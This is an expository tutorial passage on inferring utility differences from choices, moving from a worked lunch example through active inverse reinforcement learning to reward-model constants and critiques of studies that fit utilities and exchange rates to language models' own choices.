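Their distributions describe how tastes vary between travellers, but a posterior for one person's time cost has the same problem. Carson and Czajkowski (2019), in *A new baseline model for estimating willingness to pay*, show this for uncertainty about an estimate. They divide one normally distributed coefficient by another, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.51. The standard deviation of the simulated ratio was 24 with 1,000 draws, 303 with a million and 12,770 with 100 million. The median was 0.97 each time.

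The simplest precaution is to compute the ratio within each draw and report its median and percentiles, which always exist. If the decision requires a mean, the observer has to change the model. Carson and Czajkowski write the price effect as an exponential, which keeps it positive and makes the mean finite, though the estimate can still be very large if people hardly respond to price. Daly and colleagues favour estimating the ratio directly. For Bob, the observer would put a prior on the number of extra steps he would walk for a salad and another on the time cost, then multiply the two to get Δ. The first prior is about walking distances, which most people can judge more easily than utilities.

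### Moving Veg 25 steps farther away

These checks add no information about Bob. To learn more about him, we need to see him make a new choice. Suppose again that Bob makes no mistakes, has a known time cost of 0.1 per step, and walked six extra steps to Veg. Veg then moves to 25 steps farther away than the donut shop, and Bob chooses a donut. The salad wasn't worth 25 extra steps to him, so Δ is below 2.5.

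| Prior on Δ | Mean after the first walk | Mean after both walks |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, −10 to 10 | 5.3 | 1.55 |
| Uniform, −2 to 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The gap between the two observers falls from 4 to 0.25. The second observer's mean doesn't change, because their prior had already ruled out every value above 2. The observation still tested that prior, since it would have been proved wrong if Bob had walked the 25 steps.

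The two observers still disagree about values between 2 and 2.5, and another walk can settle that too. The identified set now runs from 6 to 25 steps. If the observer next watches Bob when Veg is 15 or 16 steps farther, either choice removes about half of the set. Five walks chosen this way are enough to narrow it to a single step.

If Bob follows the softmax rule, no single walk gives a firm bound. When α is known, the observer learns most about Δ from a choice between options that Bob finds nearly equally attractive. The information is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is his probability of going to Veg, so a choice with p = 0.5 provides almost three times as much information as one with p = 0.9.

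### Choosing what to observe next

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an experimenter who can change the agent's surroundings. They distinguish representational ambiguity, which concerns only units and zero points and can't be removed by any experiment, from experimental ambiguity, which arises because the agent hasn't yet faced the right choice. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to square x, which passes through square y, so it may care only about x or it may like y as well. When the experimenter adds walls that separate the two squares, the agent's choices show that it likes y. Its choices in another layout show that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

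If the experimenter can rearrange everything, the search is very fast. They start with knockout contests between pairs of states to find the agent's most and least preferred states. They then have the agent choose between each remaining state and a gamble on those two. For example, suppose Bob likes a salad most and no lunch least. If he prefers noodles to an even chance of either, the utility of noodles is at least halfway from that of no lunch to that of a salad. Repeating the choice with adjusted odds halves the range of possible utilities each time. One environment can contain such a choice for every state, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of states to the allowed error.

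Real experimenters have less freedom. Amin and Singh therefore also tested a learner that could only add or remove walls in a 10 × 10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. Their greedy method considers a sample of mazes and picks the one that should rule out the most reward functions even if the agent's behaviour turns out to be as uninformative as possible. They measured the largest error on any square:

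| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Best result from a single maze | Above 5 |
| 25 mazes chosen at random, better of two methods | 0.97 |
| 25 mazes chosen greedily | 0.27 |

The greedy method needed 16 mazes to match the random method's final result. These numbers come from a favourable case, in which the agent makes no mistakes and the learner sees what the agent would do from every square.

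*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to softmax agents and single walks. The method estimates how much the agent's behaviour in each environment would change if its utilities were slightly different, then picks the environment where behaviour is most sensitive to whatever is still most uncertain about the utilities. In one test with 100 mazes, a version that chose actively from the start did as well after 20 walks as a method that took the mazes in turn did after 100. The main version takes the environments in turn for the first third of the walks, because the paper's proven guarantees need a reasonable first estimate, and it caught up after about 60 walks.

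The method often picked mazes in which the agent couldn't reach any goal. An agent that wanders evenly around such a maze shows that it likes all of the squares there equally. Similarly, watching Bob walk on a day when every restaurant is closed would show whether he likes the tree-lined street to Veg for its own sake. Choosing environments well made no difference when they all provided the same information. In Villin and colleagues' analysis of a new environment, part of the possible error comes from utilities that can't be tested in any of the available environments, so more walks in those environments can't reduce it.

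An observer can also design the question. In *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a robot shows a person two routes and asks which is better. The program draws several possible sets of preferences from its posterior, plans the best route for each, and looks for the pair of routes whose comparison would give the most information about the person's preferences. It also searches for the surroundings that would make the comparison most informative, for example by changing a path from grass to gravel. This resembles moving Veg to a distance at which two plausible versions of Bob would choose differently.

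They tested it on 25 people, who answered six questions per task. The researchers told participants which preferences to express, such as keeping a robot arm away from electronics, so that they could compare the estimates with known values. The table gives the median correlation between the two:

| Method | Tabletop task | Navigation task |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random routes in random surroundings | 0.75 | 0.57 |
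| Routes based on the average estimate | 0.51 | 0.38 |

The advantage over random routes was statistically significant for navigation but not for the tabletop. Participants also found CRED's questions easier to answer. As with the simulated agents above, a correlation doesn't test whether the scale is right.

Some uncertainty has no effect on the decision, so the most informative question isn't always the most useful. In the 2019 risk-aware method of Brown and colleagues, the learner asks for help where its current plan could lose the most. In one of their grids, the learner was unsure how to act near blue squares, but every route from there crossed blue, so asking about them would have been pointless, and it asked about a yellow square instead. In a test where a person criticised the learner's routes, choosing each query took 0.01 seconds, compared with 866 seconds for a method that maximised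 information. The learner learned more from each query with the slower method, so that method would suit an observer who has time to compute and whose queries are hard to obtain.

Psychologists use similar methods with human volunteers. *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting* describes a program that uses a person's earlier answers to pick the next question. All these methods rely on a formal choice model to predict what each answer would reveal. If that model leaves out temptation, nothing in it would lead the program to ask Bob to book his lunch a day early.

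### A model report

Here is how the observer could report Δ after the two walks, with Veg 6 and then 25 steps farther away than the donut shop:

> Bob would walk about 15.5 extra steps on a dry day to eat at Veg instead of the donut shop (posterior mean; 90% interval 7 to 24 steps). Each step is known to lower his utility by 0.1. The estimate assumes that Bob makes no mistakes, knows the streets and opening hours, and doesn't discount, and it uses a uniform prior from −100 to 100 steps. Under this choice model, the two walks only narrow the answer to between 6 and 25 steps, and the prior determines how probability is spread within that range. A uniform prior from −20 to 20 steps lowers the mean to 13. If Bob follows the softmax rule with α = 1 instead of choosing without mistakes, the mean stays at 15.5, but the interval widens to −15 to 46 steps and the probability that he prefers Veg falls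 from 1 to 0.81.

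## Utility differences inferred for and from language models

Developers of language models use the formula for Bob's choice between two restaurants to learn which answers people prefer. Other researchers apply it to the models themselves, by having a model choose between pairs of outcomes and fitting utilities to its choices. In both cases, as with Bob, the choices give information about differences in utility, yet people often quote the score of a single answer or outcome.

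### Reward models and the constant in each prompt

A reward model is a program that scores answers. To train one, a developer shows people a prompt (a question or request) with two answers, and records which answer they prefer. The usual choice model comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If r(x, A) is the score of answer A to prompt x, then

P(A preferred to B on prompt x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

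This is the softmax rule for two options, with α fixed at 1 and the score difference in place of Δ. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

Only answers to the same prompt ever meet in this formula. We can therefore add a constant to the score of every answer to a prompt, and a different constant for every prompt, without changing the probability of any comparison:

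| | Score of A | Score of B | Difference | Probability that people prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Prompt 2 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Prompt 2 with 6 subtracted | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |

The answers to prompt 2 seem much better than the answers to prompt 1. If we subtract 6 from the rewards of the answers to prompt 2, they seem worse, but the reward model fits the data exactly as well. This is because nobody compared an answer to one prompt with an answer to the other, just as nobody saw Bob choose between the restaurants near work and those near home.

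The differences of 1.0 and 0.5 show that people agreed more often about prompt 1. The gap in quality may have been larger for that prompt, or its answers may have been easier to judge.

In practice, a reward model is a neural network that uses the same weights for every prompt, so training does fix some constant for each one. That constant depends on the network's design, its starting weights and how it generalises between prompts. If a developer builds a training set from every answer that scores above 3, both answers to prompt 2 are included and both answers to prompt 1 are left out, although nothing in the comparisons justifies this. Comparing two language models' average scores on the same list of prompts is safer, because each constant enters both averages equally and cancels in the difference.

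The constants are also harmless in the most common kind of training, which rewards high scores but penalises the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. The original behaviour corresponds to Bob's default, and a weaker penalty corresponds to a larger α. As in Ortega's analysis of defaults, adding a constant that depends only on the prompt does not change the resulting choices. If the original model gives A and B equal probability and α is 1, scores of 7.0 and 6.5 lead to probabilities of 62% and 38%, and so do scores of 1.0 and 0.5.

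### Uncertainty about a score and about a difference

A single reward model gives each answer one score, with no indication of how reliable that score is. Developers commonly represent this uncertainty in two ways. The first is an ensemble, a group of reward models trained from different starting weights or on different samples of the comparisons. Developers treat each model as one draw from the posterior. The second is a Bayesian last layer, which needs only one network. The final step of a reward model is usually a weighted sum of features that earlier steps computed from the prompt and the answer. The developer keeps those features fixed and infers a probability distribution over the weights.

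If f_A and f_B are the two answers' lists of features, and Σ holds the variances and covariances of the weights, the uncertainty of the difference is

Var(r(x, A) − r(x, B)) = (f_A − f_B)ᵀ Σ (f_A − f_B)

A feature that both answers share to the same degree cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, however uncertain its weight is. For example, if both answers are equally polite, the developer's uncertainty about how much people value politeness doesn't affect the difference. Each score can therefore be very uncertain while the difference is nearly certain, as happened with the utilities of Veg and Donut.

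An ensemble shows why a choice between answers should use the differences. Three reward models score two answers to one prompt:

| Reward model | Answer A | Answer B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | +1.0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 3.0 | +1.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

A cautious developer might pick the answer with the higher lowest score, but that choice can depend on an arbitrary constant. Here the rule picks B, whose lowest score is 1.0, over A, whose lowest is 0.5. Adding 6 to both of model 3's scores doesn't affect its fit, but it raises them to 6.5 for A and 7.0 for B. The lowest scores are then 4.5 for A and 3.0 for B, so the same rule picks A. Subtracting one standard deviation from each answer's mean score, another common form of caution, gives the same reversal.

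The last column doesn't change when we add the 6. Answer A leads by 0.67 on average. In the worst case, picking A loses 0.5 and picking B loses 1.5, so a cautious developer should pick A too.

Errors in the differences matter more as the developer searches through more answers. Suppose 100 answers are equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The top answer's score will be about 2.5 too high on average, and its lead over the others will come entirely from error. If all 100 scores share the same error, it has no effect on the choice, however large it is.

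Neither method captures all of the uncertainty. A Bayesian last layer leaves out uncertainty about the features. The members of an ensemble usually learn from the same data and start from the same language model, so they can all make the same mistake, in which case their disagreement understates the uncertainty.

### Utilities fitted to a model's own choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had language models make the choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and showed them in pairs to 23 models. For each pair, they asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the two outcomes. To reduce the number of questions, their program focused on pairs with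 similar estimated utilities and few earlier comparisons.

They then fitted a random-utility model of the kind McFadden used, with normal distributions in place of the Gumbel. Every outcome has a utility that varies from one question to the next, with its own mean μ and variance σ²:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given number. If x has a mean 1 higher than y and both variances are 1, the model picks x 76% of the time. If y's variance is 7 instead, the model picks x only 64% of the time. Choices between x and y alone can't show whether the difference in means is small or one of the variances is large, so the variances have to be estimated from each outcome's comparisons with all the others. The level and scale of the means are again conventions.

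Larger models made more consistent choices. Mazeika and colleagues looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. In the largest models, less than 1% of sampled triples were cycles. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices better for larger models. A later version of the paper gives an accuracy of 92.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, compared with 50.3% for random answers. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

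### How utilities become exchange rates

The best-known results are exchange rates between lives. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 lives in the United States for one in Japan, and roughly 10 Christian lives for one atheist life. To get these numbers, they estimated a utility for each of several quantities of a good X, such as lives saved in one country, and drew a logarithmic curve through them:

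U_X(N) = a_X × ln(N) + b_X

N is the number of lives, b_X is the utility of saving one, and the slope a_X sets how much each further multiplication of N adds. Setting two countries' curves equal gives the numbers of lives that have the same utility. If the slopes are the same, the exchange rate for countries 1 and 2 is

lives in country 1 per life in country 2 = exp((b_2 − b_1) / a)

The slope is the unit here, as the time cost was for Bob, so the rate doesn't depend on the level or scale of the utilities.

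The exponential makes the rate sensitive to errors in the estimated slope, though. An estimated rate of 10 to 1 means a difference of 2.3 times the estimated slope. If the true slope is 20% lower than the estimate, the rate is 18 to 1, and if it is 20% higher, the rate is 7 to 1.

When the slopes differ, the exchange rate depends on the number of lives, so reporting a single rate can mislead readers. Suppose saving N people has a utility of 0.5 × ln(N) in country 1 and 1 + 0.25 × ln(N) in country 2. Saving one life in country 2 then has the same utility as saving 7.4 in country 1, but saving 100 lives in country 2 has the same utility as saving only 74 in country 1.

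To see how much the curve contributes, suppose the fitted utilities in country 1 are 1 for saving 10 people and 2 for saving 100. We want to know how many of these people equal a single person in another country. Two curves that pass through both points give different answers:

| Utility of saving the other person | What the ranking shows | Logarithmic curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Between 10 and 100 | 32 | 55 |
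| 3 | More than 100 | 1,000 | 190 |

The second column requires only the order of the outcomes. Anything more precise comes from the curve, and estimates beyond the tested quantities depend almost entirely on it. Mazeika and colleagues found that logarithmic curves often fitted very well, and they excluded any good whose curve had a mean squared error above 0.05. This supports estimates between the tested quantities but can't support estimates beyond them.

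*Cash or Comfort?* (2025) avoids the curve by looking for the amount of money at which a model starts to accept an offer on a user's behalf, for example in return for an extra hour of waiting. This measures a switching point directly, but the point still depends on the wording. Most models reasonably required more money when the wait was for a medical appointment. However, stating the user's gender also changed the amount for every model except Llama, and for most models the change was nearly the same for men and women.

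### Option order

When GPT-4o has no clear preference between two outcomes, it tends to answer "A" whichever outcome is labeled "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B". In an example from Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o had to choose between a car and $3,000 and answered "A" in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. They interpret the constant "A" as a way to express indifference when the question requires a choice. Averaging over the two orders then gives each outcome 50%, and they found that this averaging made the utilities fit much better.

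A model can also have a real preference even if it always answers "A". Suppose one outcome's utility is 1 higher than the other's, and being listed first adds 5 to the log odds of choosing either one. The model then picks the better outcome 99.8% of the time when it is listed first and 1.8% of the time when it is listed second. The average is 50.8%, which looks like indifference, but without the position effect it would be 73%. Averaging the log odds instead gives (6 − 4)/2 = 1, the correct difference. Ten answers in each order are too few to measure probabilities so close to 0 and 1, but some models also output the probability of each possible next word, which can be used instead.

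*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses those probabilities to test whether the choices can be interpreted in terms of utilities. One condition is that two labels for the same alternative must receive equal probability. An experimenter can therefore offer the same outcome as both A and B, and any departure from one half measures the bias towards a label. Another measure is the probability that the model answers with one of the options offered.

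### Neutral answers and different wording

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o on two scales. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, GPT-4o picked the middle for every pair, so all 11 countries received the same score. On a four-point scale without a middle, its answers ranked the countries. Khan and colleagues conclude that the question format largely creates such preferences.

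This is good evidence against reading a forced choice as a strong preference, but it doesn't show that the exchange rates only reflect tie-breaking. A model that only broke ties would switch as soon as the other option saved more people, and a rate of 10 to 1 means that GPT-4o did not. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and fitted no curves, so their experiment doesn't estimate a rate comparable to the original. Developers also train models to express equal regard for people, which could produce the neutral answers regardless of the forced choices. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o may deny such a preference when asked outright.

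The exchange rates depended heavily on the wording. A reader reran the paper's released code, changing only the options so that each also stated who would die. In these runs, the original wording gave 6.2 American lives per Japanese life, and the new wording gave 1.7. The rate between Christian and atheist lives fell from 5.9 to 1.4. Nigeria, Japan and the United States stayed in the same order, but the utility difference between Japan and the United States, measured in slopes, shrank by about 70%.

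The reader argued that the original question could be about which piece of news is more welcome. News that a patient was saved also implies that someone was ill, and its value can depend on how surprising the illness is. The paper's first author replied that the question deliberately concerns states of the world relative to an assumed baseline, so an option that adds deaths describes a different state and may have a different utility. The author agreed that the models don't have a single utility function, and added that letting them reason before answering brings the exchange rates much closer to 1.

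That reply is a reasonable defence of the fitted utilities, but it narrows what the exchange rates mean. The rate falls from 6.2 to 1.7 when the question spells out the deaths, and a real case would include far more detail than that, so the rate is a poor guide to what GPT-4o would recommend if lives were at stake.

In their own checks on wording, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, rephrased the questions, changed the option labels and placed the questions after long software logs. The utilities from these variants were highly correlated for both GPT-4o and its smaller version. These results are compatible with the reader's results, because a correlation doesn't test the size of the differences.

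Similar questions still produce large ratios in some newer models. *frontier llm race sex exchange rates*, a forum post about a blogger's rerun, reports that GPT-5's choices implied that a white life was worth about a twentieth of a non-white life, while Grok 4 Fast treated the groups about equally. The blogger used much the same method, so the objections about wording apply to these figures too.

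### One ranking or several

Checking for cycles is a weak test of the choice model. Suppose a language model prefers x to y 70% of the time and y to z 80% of the time. If its choices come from a single ranking with the same independent noise for every outcome, it must prefer x to z at least 80% of the time. A rate of 65% would violate this rule, known as strong stochastic transitivity, without creating a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested the rule and found significant violations for every model on every dataset. It concludes that no single ranking with this kind of noise can explain the choices.

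This objection applies only partly to Mazeika and colleagues' utilities, because each outcome has its own variance. Suppose x has a mean of 2 and a variance of 9, while y and z have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.1. Then y beats z 99% of the time, but x beats z only 75% of the time. The violations still rule out the Bradley-Terry model for these choices, and they mean that a percentage can't be converted into a utility difference without a good account of the noise.

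*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave models 12 sets of moral dilemmas, one for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders. A single ranking of moral principles was the most successful description, but none of the tested descriptions fit any model in all 12 sets. A mixture of several consistent rankings did not fit any model in a majority of sets. The two studies' results therefore conflict on whether several rankings are the right replacement for one. Both suggest that an observer should fit each context separately before assuming that a utility difference in one context carries over to another.

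### Whether the utilities predict anything else

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether the utilities affect how well a model performs. They first repeated the fitting procedure on seven newer models in four areas: religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fits predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and none of the 28 fits fell below 88.9%.

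Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. The prompt said that if the text won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three language models judged the texts without knowing which was which. Zhou and Ackerman ran 8,400 such comparisons, along with others that changed something else in the prompt:

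| Change to the prompt | Share of comparisons won by the changed version |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome instead of a low-utility one | 51.2% |
| An appeal for effort added | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the result is consistent with no effect. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. Prompts with high-utility outcomes also didn't beat a prompt with no outcome.

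In the experiment, the utilities predict what a model will answer when asked to choose, but not how hard it will work for what it chose, although the word "preference" covers both. The utilities may still predict behaviour that resembles choosing. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and patterns of refusal, while effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

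### Asking a language model about Bob

An observer can also use a language model to estimate someone else's utilities. Bob's friend could describe Bob to a chatbot and ask how likely he is to choose each restaurant. If it answers 70% for Veg and 30% for Donut, and the restaurants are equally far away, the softmax rule with α = 1 gives a Δ of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This number is a prediction about Bob, so it doesn't measure what the language model would choose.

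Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) examined predictions of this kind in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*. They asked nine models for the probabilities that travellers of various ages and education levels would fly to each of 300 airports, and checked whether the findings held for restaurants and consumer products. They did not fit utilities. Each model's most probable options stabilised quickly over repeated requests, but different models gave different answers. They measured the difference between two distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.36 to 0.50 between Llama models of different sizes, compared with 0.13 to 0.33 when they changed details of the prompt for a single model. Two sizes of Llama gave the same five most probable airports in fewer than 13% of cases.

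The friend could therefore ask one chatbot many times, get nearly the same Δ every time, and still get a Δ with the opposite sign from another chatbot. Agreement between repeated answers measures how consistent the chatbot is, not how much it knows about Bob. If the friend uses the answer at all, it belongs in the prior, with enough spread to cover what other models would have answered. The friend should then update that prior using Bob's own lunch choices.
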